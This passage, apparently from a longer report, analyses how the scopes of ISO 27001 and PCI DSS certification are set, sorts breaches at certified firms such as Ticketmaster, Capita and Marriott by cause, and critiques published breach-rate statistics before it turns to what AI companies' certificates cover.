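ISO 27001 has no equivalent of the card number, meaning a kind of information that brings a system into scope wherever it turns up. Clause 4.3 of the standard makes the organisation itself responsible for setting the boundaries of its information security management system. In doing so it has to consider the internal and external issues that affect its security, the requirements of interested parties such as customers and regulators, and the "interfaces and dependencies" between its own activities and those of other organisations. It also has to put the scope in writing. (ISO 42001, the AI counterpart, has a similar clause with the same number.)

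An interface is a point where something inside the scope exchanges information or services with something outside it, and a dependency is something outside that the inside cannot do without. If Larkfield certifies only its payment service, the feed of card records to the research cluster is an interface, and the password server that the whole company shares is a dependency. *Key scoping factors when pursuing ISO 27001 certification*, advice from the security assessment firm Coalfire, counts suppliers and also a company's own departments, such as a human resources department that trains in-scope staff. This is more sensible than counting only suppliers, which the clause's reference to *other* organisations might suggest.

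Clause 4.3 only requires a company to consider these factors. It does not require the company to include a department that the certified service depends on. Coalfire describes the resulting freedom as "extensive". A company can leave out its headquarters or have a scope with no physical site.

Coalfire also writes openly about how scope affects cost. Certifiers base the length of an audit on the number of people in scope. Departments that the company classes as interfaces or dependencies don't count, so moving a department from "in scope" to "interface" makes the audit shorter and probably cheaper. Coalfire advises companies not to "over-scope", and to include people, systems and sites only after weighing the costs against the expected benefits. Larkfield makes the same calculation in the model above, though the advice is sensible for a client, who gains little from paying an auditor to interview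 the sales team. Coalfire was writing about the 2013 edition of the standard, but the 2022 edition also leaves the choice of scope to the organisation.

ISO 27001 also limits which security controls a company can leave out. Its annex lists 93 controls, such as access restrictions and backups. The company has to choose the controls its risks call for, compare them with the annex to check that it has not missed any, and use its Statement of Applicability to justify each one it leaves out. It may not leave out any of the standard's main clauses. A buyer can learn a good deal about the certified part of a company from this document. But even a statement with all 93 controls in place does not cover a research cluster outside the scope, and a buyer could easily assume that it covers the whole company.

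### What certifiers have to check

Two further standards bind certifiers. ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers certifiers of every kind of management system, contains the rules described earlier against misleading scope statements and against implying that a certificate covers more than its scope. ISO/IEC 27006-1, which replaced an older text in 2024, adds rules for information security.

The additions are the closest thing in the ISO system to PCI SSC's test for connected systems. A certifier must ensure that the client's risk assessment reflects its activities and extends to the boundaries of the scope. It must also ensure that the client has addressed its interfaces to services that are not completely inside the scope, such as shared computer systems, and has included them in the risk assessment. The certificate must identify the version of the Statement of Applicability it relates to, so a buyer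 can at least ask for the right one.

If Larkfield's payment service sends real card records to an uncertified cluster, a diligent certifier can ask where the risk assessment covers this and refuse to proceed if it doesn't. But if Larkfield has listed the feed, rated the risk as moderate, and had the data scientists sign a confidentiality agreement, the certifier may be satisfied even though no auditor has looked at the cluster. Under PCI DSS, the cluster would be in scope, and Larkfield would have to meet every requirement that applied to it.

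ISO/IEC 17021-1 also requires the certifier to reduce a client's scope when the client persistently or seriously fails to meet the standard in one part of it. Excluding that part keeps the certificate from covering something that has failed, and the client must then correct its advertising. But the client keeps its certificate for the rest, and someone who sees only the new certificate cannot tell that the certifier removed anything.

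The wording of the scope statement gives little help with any of this. Brand Compliance, the Dutch certifier, advises clients to define clearly what is in scope and what is not, but both of its model ISO 27001 scope statements list only what is in scope. NEN 7510, a Dutch standard for health information, is stricter about outsourcing. If a company has outsourced part of its handling of health data, the scope statement has to make that clear.

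### Advertising a part-certificate as company-wide

A company with one certified service often describes itself as "ISO 27001 certified", and whether it may do so is disputed. In the company's defence, the phrase is true, though incomplete. No one expects a badge to give the full scope, professional buyers know that every ISO 27001 certificate has one, and anyone in doubt can ask for the certificate.

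However, the rules forbid implying that certification extends beyond its scope. A badge on Larkfield's home page names Larkfield, not its payment service, so the natural reading is that the whole company has passed. Coalfire calls sales staff a common risk because they may unintentionally suggest that the entire organisation conforms when an assessor has certified only some of its functions or locations.

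The critics have the better reading of the rule, but it is hard to enforce. ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not define what counts as implying. If a company mentions its certification on product packaging, it must name itself, the type of management system and standard, and the certifier, but it does not have to state the scope. A company can therefore follow the packaging instructions and still give shoppers the impression that the rule forbids. The certifier has to act against misleading claims, but the offender is its paying client. It can demand a correction, suspend or withdraw the certificate, or publicise the offence.

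### What each approach can miss

PCI DSS derives the scope from where cardholder data goes, so two competent assessors examining the same network should reach roughly the same answer. ISO 27001 starts from what the organisation wants certified and lets the certifier challenge it, so two identical companies can hold valid certificates with quite different scopes.

The PCI DSS method depends on the company knowing where its card data is. If a data scientist copied a table of card numbers to the research cluster two years ago and nobody knows, the rules put the cluster in scope, but the company will leave it out in good faith. The method also protects only card data. Larkfield holds its shops' bank details and its employees' records, and PCI DSS requires nothing for these if they are on a separate system that cannot affect card data. An intruder who shut down the payment service for a week without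 taking any card numbers would do the shops great harm, but PCI DSS is not designed to prevent that kind of harm.

ISO 27001 can cover all of this, because a management system can deal with any information the organisation cares about, and with keeping services running as well as keeping information secret. Its weakness is that the organisation chooses which parts of itself to have certified. A company that knows its cluster holds card numbers can leave the cluster out of scope, write a paragraph about the interface, and still be certified. Under PCI DSS, Requirement 12.9.2 obliges a service provider like Larkfield to tell customers, on request, its compliance status and which requirements it is responsible for. PCI SSC adds that the provider should give them enough evidence to verify that the assessment covered the services they use. A shop owner who relies on Larkfield's ISO 27001 certificate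 can ask the same questions, but ISO 27001 gives them no comparable right to an answer.

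## Breaches at firms that had passed an assessment

If narrow scopes are dangerous in practice, intruders should sometimes have broken into certified companies through systems that no assessor examined. To show that this happened in a given breach, we need to know where the intruder got in and whether that system was in scope, because the intruder may instead have defeated a control that the assessor checked and approved.

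Breaches at firms that had passed an assessment fall into four kinds. In an excluded entry, the intruder comes in through a system that the rules allowed the firm to leave out of scope. In a wrong exclusion, the firm left out a system that the rules put in scope. In a breach of unprotected data, the harm falls on information that the standard does not cover. In a failed control, a control within scope was missing or did not work. Failed controls count against the view that narrow scope explains these breaches, since a wider scope would not have helped.

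The most detailed records come from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, which publishes long penalty notices. The well-known American cases rely on second-hand accounts and are harder to classify.

### Ticketmaster's chatbot

In 2018 Ticketmaster UK's website had a chatbot made by a supplier, Inbenta. The chatbot was a script, a small program that runs in the visitor's browser, and the browser loaded it directly from Inbenta's servers. Ticketmaster put it on several pages, including the payment page, where it could read whatever customers typed. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2020), an attacker altered the script on Inbenta's servers in February 2018 so that it copied what customers typed, including card numbers and security codes. The copying continued until 23 June.

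Ticketmaster had treated the chatbot as outside the scope of PCI DSS, so it had not required Inbenta to comply with the standard. It argued that the chatbot was there to help customers and was never meant to store, process or transmit card data. The ICO concluded that a chatbot on a payment page was in scope whatever its purpose, because the version of the standard then in force covered anything connected to the cardholder data environment, including purchased software. This seems right, since the danger to cardholders depends on what someone who took over the chatbot could do, not on what it was for.

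Because of the exclusion, Ticketmaster missed several PCI DSS requirements. It did no risk assessment when it added the chatbot, although the standard called for one after any significant change to the payment environment. It also had no written agreement with Inbenta about who was responsible for card data, and it did not check each year whether Inbenta complied with the standard. Ticketmaster had its own programme for vetting suppliers, but it vetted Inbenta only in 2013 and 2018, and it finished the second round after the attack had begun.

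Ticketmaster also said that chatbots on payment pages were normal in the industry and that nobody could have foreseen the attack. In response to the second claim, the regulator cited a dozen publications on the risks of suppliers and their scripts, the earliest from 2014. If the first claim is true, other shops were presumably leaving similar scripts out of scope, which would make their certificates less reliable too.

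Inbenta held an ISO 27001 certificate, which Ticketmaster cited in its defence. The ICO gave the certificate little weight, partly because ISO 27001 does not apply directly to software development. The regulator did not need to ask about the certificate's scope, because even a certificate covering all of Inbenta would not have been evidence that its script was safe on Ticketmaster's payment page.

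The investigation of the breach also had a scope problem. In April 2018 the bank Monzo gave Ticketmaster what it called "smoking gun" proof. A customer had mistyped a card's expiry date on Ticketmaster's site, and the same card and wrong date then appeared in an attempted fraud. In May, Ticketmaster hired four forensics firms, but its instructions at first covered only Windows systems and so left out suppliers' scripts. The firms also concentrated on a suspected breach in Australia. In June they reported that they had scanned 117 terabytes of data and found no malicious software. Ticketmaster found the malicious code on 23 June, when it finally put a test payment through its own page and watched where the data went.

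About 9.4 million customers in Europe were warned that they might be affected, and Barclays counted around 60,000 compromised cards. The ICO fined Ticketmaster £1.25 million and called its reliance on Inbenta negligent. Ticketmaster appealed. The law firm Lewis Silkin reports in *Ticketmaster's High Court ticket to ride* that Ticketmaster denied any breach of duty and blamed Inbenta's "false and misleading assurances".

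The regulator's findings concern what PCI DSS required of Ticketmaster, whether or not an assessor had passed the company. The case is therefore good evidence that a company can leave a dangerous system out of scope while believing the rules allow it, but it does not show that an assessor accepted the exclusion.

### Capita's untested systems

Capita is a large British outsourcing company whose pensions subsidiary works for more than 600 pension schemes. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) about its 2023 breach lists ISO 27001 among the relevant standards and adds that Capita "is an accredited organisation", but does not state there which parts of the group the certificate covered. The case therefore cannot be used as evidence of what ISO 27001 certificates leave out. However, Capita also limited its penetration testing to the systems it thought worth testing, and the notice describes in detail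 what happened on systems it left out.

Capita ran 139 penetration tests in the year before the breach, but none of the systems the attack affected had met the company's criteria for testing. Eight of the nine affected business units held especially sensitive data, such as health records or information about religion. The pensions subsidiary accounted for 5.7 million of the 6.7 million people whose data the intruder took, and apparently nobody had ever tested its systems. The ICO criticised Capita for ignoring the sensitivity of the data when it decided what to test.

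The tests on other parts of the company had found the weakness that the intruder probably used. When an administrator logs in to a Windows machine, the machine keeps a scrambled copy of the password in its memory. An intruder who controls that machine can take the copy and pose as the administrator. The usual defence is to stop powerful accounts from logging in to ordinary machines, but Capita had not done this. Testers reported the problem in August 2022, and again in January and February 2023, in different business units. Capita fixed it in one of these units on 22 March 2023, the day the intruder got into the network, but had still not fixed it in another.

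Capita said it could not analyse its test reports as a whole because its business units ran their own tests, but its policy required them to send every report to a central security office. The ICO accepted that testing every system might not be practical. It expected Capita either to test the systems holding large amounts of sensitive data or to apply the lessons from its other tests to them. This partly supports narrow assessments, since a test of one system can be informative about an out-of-scope system with the same setup, provided somebody acts on the findings.

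A security control also failed. The intruder got in when a malicious file reached an employee's device, probably without the employee noticing. Capita's monitoring raised an alert within ten minutes, but the security team took 58 hours to isolate the device. By then the intruder had been using an administrator's account for more than two days, and later copied close to a terabyte of data and released ransomware. A prompt response to the alert might have prevented most of this, regardless of what Capita had tested.

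Capita admitted the infringements and agreed to pay £14 million, down from the £45 million the regulator first proposed. The notice attributes the breach to Capita's failure to limit what intruders could do inside its network and its slow response to alerts. Poor choices about what to test contributed to the first failure, but Capita had known about the weakness for at least seven months.

### Marriott's guest records

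In 2014 an attacker planted code on a device in the systems of Starwood, a hotel group that Marriott later bought. The attacker remained undetected until September 2018. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2020), the breach affected up to 339 million guests, and about 30 million of the records related to people in the European Economic Area.

Simmons & Simmons' *Marriott penalty notice*, another law firm's summary, describes how the attacker harvested login details from the memory of Starwood's machines and exported copies of database contents between April 2015 and May 2016. The attacker also installed software on other devices to search for payment card data. An alert from a monitoring tool called Guardium on 7 September 2018 led to the discovery. As Stephenson Harwood also reports, the tool applied to certain database tables containing card details.

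So the alarm covered card data and not the rest of the guest database. Marriott probably gave the card tables extra monitoring because of PCI DSS, although that is an inference. If so, the standard deserves some credit, because the alarm exposed an intruder who had been in the system for four years. But the alarm would not have detected someone who read only the tables holding guests' other information.

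The regulator made a similar point about Marriott. It acknowledged that Marriott had implemented the card industry's guidance, but said that following guidance on specific types of data does not reduce a company's responsibility for "all of the personal data it holds" (quoted in Clifford Chance, *Information Commissioner imposes second significantly reduced GDPR penalty*, 2020). Simmons & Simmons' summary lists insufficient monitoring of privileged accounts among the four main failings the regulator found.

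Marriott is the clearest case of harm to unprotected data, but one of its controls also failed. Marriott had hired an outside firm to carry out PCI DSS audits. According to Bird & Bird's *Information Commissioner fines Marriott International Inc. £18.4 million*, the audit reports wrongly stated that multi-factor authentication, an extra login check beyond a password, was in place on the systems concerned. A wider scope would not have fixed this error, because the auditor had considered the right control and got the answer wrong.

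The regulator thought it reasonable for Marriott to have relied on those reports. A couple of weeks later, in its Ticketmaster decision, it gave Inbenta's ISO 27001 certificate little weight. The two decisions are less inconsistent than they look, because the PCI DSS reports contained a specific claim about the control in question, while Inbenta's certificate concerned how the company managed security in general. A company that reads an assessment closely and relies on what it states may therefore have a defence that it would not have if it relied only on the existence of a certificate.

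The final fine was £18.4 million, down from the £99.2 million originally proposed. According to WiredGov's *ICO fines Marriott International Inc £18.4million*, it covered only the period from 25 May 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation took effect. It is therefore a poor measure of the harm over the whole four years. Marriott (2020) announced that it would not appeal, but it did not admit liability.

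### Heartland and Target

The American cases come from *Best Practices to Obtain and Maintain PCI Compliance* (Blackwell, 2018), a University of Oregon master's project that collects published accounts of large card breaches. A breach at Heartland Payment Systems began in 2007, went unnoticed until October 2008 and affected 130 million records, the most in any breach up to that time. The intruder used a flaw in eight-year-old code behind an online form. Heartland held a PCI DSS certification from an outside assessor when the breach happened, and it had passed a few assessments with the flaw already there.

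Heartland's assessors should have treated the form as in scope, since it gave the intruder a path to card data. If they left it out, the case counts as a wrong exclusion, but if they included it and missed the flaw several times, it counts as a failed control. The second explanation is quite plausible, because a flaw buried in old code is easy to miss. Either way, the certificate gave Heartland's customers less assurance than they had reason to expect.

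Target, the American retailer, had passed a PCI DSS audit and spent $1.6 million on a malware detection tool before a breach in November and December 2013 affected over 70 million of its customers. The intruders got in with login details stolen through one of its suppliers. Target's audit result alone does not show whether the breach came through something outside the audit's scope or through a failed control. An audit of Target would not normally extend to the supplier's own computers. But Target was responsible for the supplier's login to its network and for whatever separated that login from the card systems, so if the auditor had approved a barrier that did not work, the breach was a failed control.

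The breach at Global Payments, a card processor, is even harder to classify because it could fit any of the four kinds. Blackwell reports that the company had passed routine compliance tests before the 2012 breach of about 1.5 million card records, and that the likely cause was unauthorised use of an account.

### Sorting the cases

| Company | What had passed | Where the intruder got in | Was that place in scope? | People or records | Kind |
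|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticketmaster UK | The supplier's ISO 27001 certificate | Supplier's script on the payment page | Yes under PCI DSS, but Ticketmaster left it out | 9.4 million people warned | Wrong exclusion |
| Capita | ISO 27001, scope unclear | Employee's device | Outside Capita's own penetration testing | 6.7 million people | Failed control, made worse by untested systems |
| Marriott | PCI DSS audits | Device in Starwood's systems | Unclear | Up to 339 million guests | Unprotected data and a failed control |
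| Heartland | PCI DSS, more than once | Online form | It should have been | 130 million records | Failed control or wrong exclusion |
| Target | PCI DSS audit | Supplier's login | Unclear | Over 70 million customers | Excluded entry or failed control |

None of these cases is a clear example of an excluded entry, in which an assessor correctly left a system out of scope and the intruder came in through it. For card data, this is partly a matter of definition, because under the PCI DSS rules on connected systems, a breach through an excluded system nearly always means that the system should have been in scope. ISO 27001 has no such rules, so an excluded entry should be easier to find at an ISO-certified company. But finding one requires a breach report that states the certificate's scope, and even the notice on Capita, at more than 130 pages, mentions the certificate only in passing in its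 list of standards.

Failed controls are at least as common in the table as scope problems, and Capita and Marriott had both. This is a reason for caution in blaming scope for the breaches, because a company careless enough to leave out an important system may well be careless about the systems it includes. Widening the scope of its certificate would then fix only one of its problems.

Five cases are too few to show how common each kind is. All five involve large companies whose breaches were big enough to attract public attention. The ICO issues a penalty notice only when it finds a company at fault, so its notices always describe failures. As with PCI SSC's warning about excluded systems, the evidence leaves out companies that had no breach, whether their certificates were narrow or broad. The cases show that wrong exclusions happen at major companies and can be costly, but not that excluded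 systems are riskier on average than included ones.

### The claim that no breached firm was compliant

The card industry has long responded to cases like Heartland by maintaining that no company has ever been found to comply with PCI DSS at the time of its breach. If this is right, the standard works and the breached companies were not following it.

Whether the claim is true depends on what "comply" means. If it means that an assessor has certified the company, Heartland is a counterexample. The industry uses a stricter definition, under which the company must actually have been meeting every requirement on the day of the breach. A certified company can fail that test, so the claim may well be true. But then it doesn't reassure the shop owner in the Larkfield example, who can see a certificate but not whether the company is meeting every requirement today.

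The stricter claim is also weaker evidence for the standard than it seems, because many companies that never suffer a breach do not fully comply either. Blackwell cites figures from Verizon, a telecoms company that also assesses merchants. In 2011, only 21% of the organisations in its survey had stayed compliant since their previous assessment. In 2017, 52.5% of the merchants it checked between assessments were still meeting every requirement, a slightly smaller share than in 2016.

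Suppose investigators look at ten breached companies and find them all non-compliant. If compliance had no effect on the risk of a breach, the chance of this result would be s¹⁰, where s is the share of all companies that the same investigation would find non-compliant.

| Share of companies that would fail (s) | Chance that all ten fail anyway |
|---|---|
| 47.5%, from Verizon's 2017 figure | 0.06% |
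| 79%, from Verizon's 2011 figure | 9% |
| 95%, an invented figure for a very thorough search | 60% |

Ten failures out of ten would be strong evidence that compliance and breaches are connected with the 2017 figure, but almost no evidence with the invented 95%. Even strong evidence would not show what causes the connection, since well-managed companies may be better at both compliance and security. An investigation after a breach is probably closer to the thorough search than to one of Verizon's routine checks, because the investigators know that something went wrong, can often see where, and may spend weeks on it. Nobody investigates companies that have not had a breach in the same way, so the right value of s is unknown.

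Card companies can fine a merchant's bank between $5,000 and $100,000 a month for non-compliance, and the bank typically passes the fine on to the merchant. In Minnesota, Nevada and Washington, according to Blackwell, state law allows people to sue a retailer that was non-compliant during a breach. A finding of non-compliance therefore helps to move the cost onto the merchant and protects the reputation of the standard. Most such findings may be accurate, but these incentives are a reason to have them made by someone other than the organisations that benefit.

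Even an accurate finding of non-compliance usually doesn't show whether the earlier assessment was sound. The assessor and the investigator saw the company at different times. Assessors also can't examine everything, and may have checked a reasonable sample that didn't include the faulty machine. A competent assessment can still miss a weakness that looks obvious once an intruder has used it.

The industry explains breaches at certified companies by saying that they let their compliance lapse between assessments. Verizon's data supports this, since roughly half the merchants in its 2017 figures had let at least one requirement slip. Ticketmaster's chatbot also fits this explanation fairly well. A company can add a script to a payment page the day after an assessment, which is why the standard required a fresh risk assessment after such a change.

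Not every breach can be explained by a firm's compliance lapsing after its assessment. Heartland's flaw was in eight-year-old code and had been there through several assessments. Marriott's auditor reported that a login check was in place when it was not. In both cases, investigators could show that the assessment had missed or misreported something because they could compare the fault with what the assessor had approved. Where they cannot make that comparison, they cannot tell whether the firm lapsed afterwards or the assessor missed the fault. To find out, someone independent would need the assessor's own records of which systems were in scope, which machines the assessor sampled, and what the tests on them found.

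## Statistics on certified firms and what they count

Every firm in the cases above had suffered a breach, so the cases cannot show whether certified firms have fewer breaches than others. That comparison requires breach rates. The published rates for certified firms look very good, which may be because certification makes firms safer or because careful firms are more likely to seek it. The count may also leave out breaches in uncertified parts of the firms.

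### One thousand certified firms

Suppose 1,000 firms each hold one certificate that covers part of the firm. In one year, 30 of them suffer a breach, and 3 of those breaches begin inside the certified environment (the systems that the certificate covers). The breach rate is 0.3% per certified environment and 3% per certified firm.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. A shop owner who wants to know how likely a supplier is to lose her customers' data needs a figure closer to 3%, unless she knows the data stays inside the certified part and nobody can reach it from outside.

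Comparing the 0.3% with a rate for whole firms is a mistake. If uncertified firms also suffer breaches at a rate of 3% a year, certification has made no difference to the firms' overall risk, but someone who compared 0.3% with 3% would conclude that it prevents nine breaches in ten.

Nor does the 0.3% show that the certified systems are safer than the rest of the firm. That depends on how much of the firm is in scope:

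| Share of the firms' systems in scope | Breaches expected inside if certified systems are no safer | Breaches that began inside | Breach rate per system, inside compared with outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 3 | The same |
| 25% | 7.5 | 3 | One third |
| 50% | 15 | 3 | One ninth |

If the certificates cover a tenth of the systems, we would expect 3 of 30 breaches to occur in certified systems even if certification had no effect. If they cover half, the certified systems are much safer, though that could be because firms chose their most secure systems to certify. Counting systems is a crude measure, since intruders prefer some to others. A breach rate per environment is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader also knows how big the environments are.

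### HITRUST's breach rate

According to HITRUST's *Trust Report 2026* (2026), 99.62% of HITRUST-certified environments had no reported breach inside them in 2025. HITRUST began in American healthcare and now certifies firms in many industries. Outside assessors check clients against HITRUST's own security standard, and HITRUST reviews every assessment before issuing a certificate, so the report is a company's account of its own product.

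The breach rate fell from 0.64% in 2022 to 0.38% in 2025, and was 0.56% over the four years as a whole. HITRUST credits the improvement to the design of its programme. But among 1,000 environments, that is a drop from about six breaches to about four, which could easily be chance.

HITRUST learns of breaches in three ways. Clients' contracts oblige them to report any breach they find in the certified environment. An assessor asks about breaches halfway through the two-year certificate, the most demanding type, but about a third of active certificates last only one year and have no such check. HITRUST also watches public sources for breaches that clients did not report. The company is probably right that certifiers who never see the underlying assessments could not match this effort. But all three methods are aimed at breaches inside the certified environment. A client does not have to report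 a ransomware attack that disables its uncertified office network.

HITRUST then compares its rate with four surveys in which 40% or more of companies reported a breach, and concludes that its kind of assurance "materially reduces the likelihood of a breach". This is the mistake described above, because the surveys asked about whole companies. The surveys also differed in what they measured. The British government's survey (43%) counted attacks as well as breaches, and an attack can fail. KPMG's (40%) covered only companies with revenue above $1 billion. In the other two, from Talker Research and the insurer Munich Re, companies said they had experienced a breach or been affected by one, with no time limit given, so a company breached in 2016 could truthfully have said yes. The surveys' rates are roughly a hundred times HITRUST's, but we can't tell from these numbers how much of the difference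 is due to certification.

The company's other comparison is better because it uses breaches that the law required firms to report. The US health department's public list gained 710 breaches in 2025. HITRUST checked the 50 that affected the most people and found that none had occurred in a certified environment. The strength of this evidence depends on how common certified environments are. If they were no safer than the rest and made up 1% of the environments at risk, there would be a 61% chance that none of the 50 breaches occurred in one. If they made up 5%, the chance would be 8%. The finding also doesn't show whether any of the 50 occurred in an uncertified part of a firm that held a certificate.

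The same report has some direct evidence on exclusions. The most demanding certificate requires clients to include their suppliers' controls in the assessment, but the two simpler ones let clients leave them out. Among holders of the simpler certificates whose suppliers were relevant, 16.9% of one type and 13.9% of the other left out at least one supplier. Those shares are modest, but these firms chose a scheme that makes it convenient to include suppliers by reusing the results of the suppliers' own assessments.

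HITRUST's reviewers also raise queries about the assessments they receive. Of these, 15% concern scope and another 16% concern requirements that an assessor has marked as not applicable. Assessments for the two-year certificate receive 15.8 queries on average, so about two would concern scope if the mix is typical. A query does not necessarily mean an error, but professional firms had already completed these assessments, and in many other schemes no one outside the firm would have raised the queries.

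### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme built around five basic technical controls, such as firewalls and prompt software updates. At the lower level, a firm assesses itself and a certifier reviews its answers. The higher level adds a test of the firm's systems.

The best-known statistic about Cyber Essentials compares insurance claims. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the government department responsible for the scheme, cites a figure from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than uncertified organisations with the same insurance policy. In a later speech, published by the UK government as *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister said certified organisations were "92% less likely" to claim and offered this as proof that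 the scheme works.

Insurance claims are a better measure than breaches in certified environments, because a firm can claim no matter which of its systems the intruder used. British firms with turnover under £20 million also get free insurance with the certificate if they certify the entire organisation. If the claims figures come from firms with that cover, those firms have no uncertified part to leave out, and one of the three explanations no longer applies.

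The firms that apply may still be the more careful ones, since two firms with the same policy can differ in everything else. The Record, a security news site, reports that just over 31,000 organisations held the certificate in early 2024, out of more than 5 million that could have. A group that small may well be unusual. The number of claims is also an imperfect measure of breaches. The free policy pays out at most £25,000, and some firms told Pye Tait Consulting that they already had better cover, which they might use instead.

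The official evaluation does not settle this, because it did not measure breaches. Pye Tait Consulting asked firms for their opinions instead, reasoning that attacks are infrequent and that firms may not want to disclose them. The survey compared 606 current or former certificate holders with 516 organisations that had never held one. Certifiers, who earn money from the scheme, passed the survey link on to their own clients. Most of the comparison group answered by telephone, and 94% of those called did not take part. Pye Tait Consulting adjusted the comparison group for size and nation but did not otherwise match the two groups, and acknowledges that this may have biased the results.

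Most users (82%) were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But when asked how far they would have put the controls in place without the certificate, their answers averaged between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10. Taken at face value, this means certification changed little and the scheme mostly attracts firms that were already careful. Pye Tait Consulting suspects that users overestimated how careful they would have been, and some interviews support this. One large business found through the scheme that 500 to 600 of its machines were near the end of their lives, and said nobody would otherwise have been watching them.

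There is stronger evidence that the controls themselves work. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 study in which the five controls dealt with 99% of 200 weaknesses that an attacker could exploit over the internet. In a 2019 study of 20 small firms, the controls fully dealt with 69% of the weaknesses found and partly dealt with another 29%. These results are evidence about the controls, not about certificates, and many businesses that report using the controls are not certified. In a 2023 government survey, a fifth of British businesses said they followed all five, many times the share that is certified.

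The minister also said that organisations that require their suppliers to hold the certificate "experience fewer third party cyber incidents". The evaluation published the same day gives this claim little support, though the minister may have had other evidence. Of 315 users who answered a question about it, 8% had noticed a reduction, 35% had not, and 57% found it too hard to say.

In the evaluation's survey, 42% of the 53 organisations that held an ISO 27001 certificate but not Cyber Essentials said they met only some of the five controls. With so few firms, the true share could be 13 percentage points higher or lower. It is still surprising that so many firms with a certified system for managing security lacked some of the basics. A narrow scope could explain part of this, if the controls were missing in departments the certificate didn't cover. Any missing within its scope would be failed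 controls, like those at Capita and Marriott.

### How many firms stay compliant

Comparing certified firms with others makes most sense if the certified firms have the controls in place. For PCI DSS, the older Verizon figures cited above showed that many do not. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) gives newer figures from interim assessments, which take place some months before the annual one, at firms nearly all of which had passed before. In 2023, 14.3% of these firms met every requirement, compared with 43.4% in 2020 and 55.4% in 2016. The figure was about as low ten years earlier. Digital Transactions, a payments trade publication, gives the failure rate at interim assessments as 88.9% in Verizon's 2014 report, which covered 2013, and 80% in the next report.

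The recent fall is less alarming than it looks. American Banker's *Full PCI compliance dips while security threats mount* reports that Verizon's 2019 figures were based on 334 assessment reports. The 2023 percentages are consistent with a sample of about 65, so 14.3% is roughly nine firms, and sampling error alone could put the true share between 8% and 25%. The reports came from six assessment firms, including Verizon, which also sells help with staying compliant and says that "bias undoubtedly exists" in the data. Verizon thinks that preparing for version 4.0 of the standard took up much of firms' time in 2023.

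Full compliance is also a harsh measure, because a firm that misses one requirement out of hundreds fails it. On average, firms were missing 7.7% of requirements in 2019 and 4.5% in 2023. By that measure they had improved, even though the share in full compliance had halved.

PCI DSS requires a firm to keep an inventory of its in-scope system components. In 2023, 27.7% of firms did not meet this requirement, which was among the three largest gaps Verizon found in the whole standard. A firm without a reliable list of its in-scope systems cannot know that it has protected them all, and its assessor may be choosing which machines to test from an incomplete list.

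*Beyond PCI*, a slide presentation by Breat, a Verizon consultant, describes compliance as having peaks and valleys around each assessment, which gives an "illusion of security". If that is right, comparing certified with uncertified firms will understate what the controls can do, because many certified firms are at a low point in their compliance at any given time. The comparison would still be a fair test of the certificate, which is what the customer sees.

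None of these figures measures breaches. Information Security Buzz reports Verizon's 2017 version of the industry's claim, that none of the firms whose card breaches Verizon had investigated was fully compliant at the time. If compliance made no difference and 85.7% of firms were non-compliant, as in 2023, the earlier calculation gives a 21% chance that ten breached firms would all be non-compliant. The breached firms also showed lower compliance on 10 of the 12 main requirements. This is better evidence that compliance makes a difference, because a high overall failure rate would not explain it, though bad management still could.

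### Who seeks a certificate

Certification can look better than it is because careful firms apply, but it can also attract untrustworthy firms. TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites displayed to reassure visitors. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) compared sites with and without the seal, using separate data on website safety. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Sites with BBBOnLine, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did better.

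TRUSTe did little to verify that its clients were trustworthy, so the seal is unlikely to have changed them much, and the gap mostly reflects who applied. A seal that is easy to get is most useful to sites that visitors would otherwise distrust. Edelman's result is about whole websites, not systems left out of scope, but a narrow scope can also make a certificate easy to get. If a firm can pass by submitting only its best service, the certificate may attract firms with problems to hide in their other services.

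Whether more careful or less careful firms seek certification probably depends on why they apply. In Pye Tait Consulting's survey, 35% of users said their main reason for first getting Cyber Essentials was that government contracts required it, which was the most common answer. These firms may want government work more than their competitors do without being any more careful.

### A study that could separate the explanations

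None of these figures can distinguish between all three explanations. Any of the three could explain HITRUST's figures. The insurance figures may avoid the counting problem, but selection could still explain them. Verizon's figures have no comparison group of uncertified firms.

Pye Tait Consulting considered collecting data from firms before they were certified and again at least a year later, but chose another design because it was quicker. The before-and-after design would have been better because it compares each firm with itself, so a firm that was always careful does not make the certificate look effective. It can still overstate the certificate's effect if firms seek certification just after a breach. Breaches are rare, so these firms would probably have fewer the next year even without certification.

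Studying contract requirements could avoid this problem, since the customer decides when the firm needs a certificate. Researchers could compare firms that had to get one to keep a contract with similar firms that did not, over the year or two before and after certification. They would need to count every breach in each firm and record whether it began inside the certificate's scope. If certification works only where assessors look, the number of breaches should drop inside the scope and stay level outside it. If firms neglect what nobody measures, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows, breaches outside the scope should rise.

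The study would need about 1,500 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the yearly breach rate from 3% to 1.5%. If it counted only breaches inside the scope, it would need nearly 16,000 in each group to detect a fall from 0.3% to 0.15%. Cyber Essentials has enough certified firms for either, at least in principle, but most schemes are much smaller.

Public records could supply some of the data on breaches. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) counts 1,969 separate breaches in official American filings from the first half of 2026. Matching these to lists of certificate holders would give a breach rate per firm that does not depend on what clients tell their certifier. Counting breaches would be better than counting victims, because one attack on the Canvas school software accounted for nearly 80% of the 343 million people affected.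 To find out where each breach began, researchers would also need the scope statement and an account of the attack. An insurer could ask for the scope statement when it sells the policy and for the account of the attack when the firm makes a claim.

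## What AI companies' certificates cover

A study that matches breaches to certificates needs a scope statement for each firm. AI companies publish at least a short description of what their certificates cover. Many have ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports, as other software firms do, but the certificate they advertise as evidence of responsible AI is ISO 42001. Their descriptions mostly list products and rarely mention training, internal use or unreleased models, although a developer's most capable system is often one it has not released yet.

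### What ISO 42001 certifies

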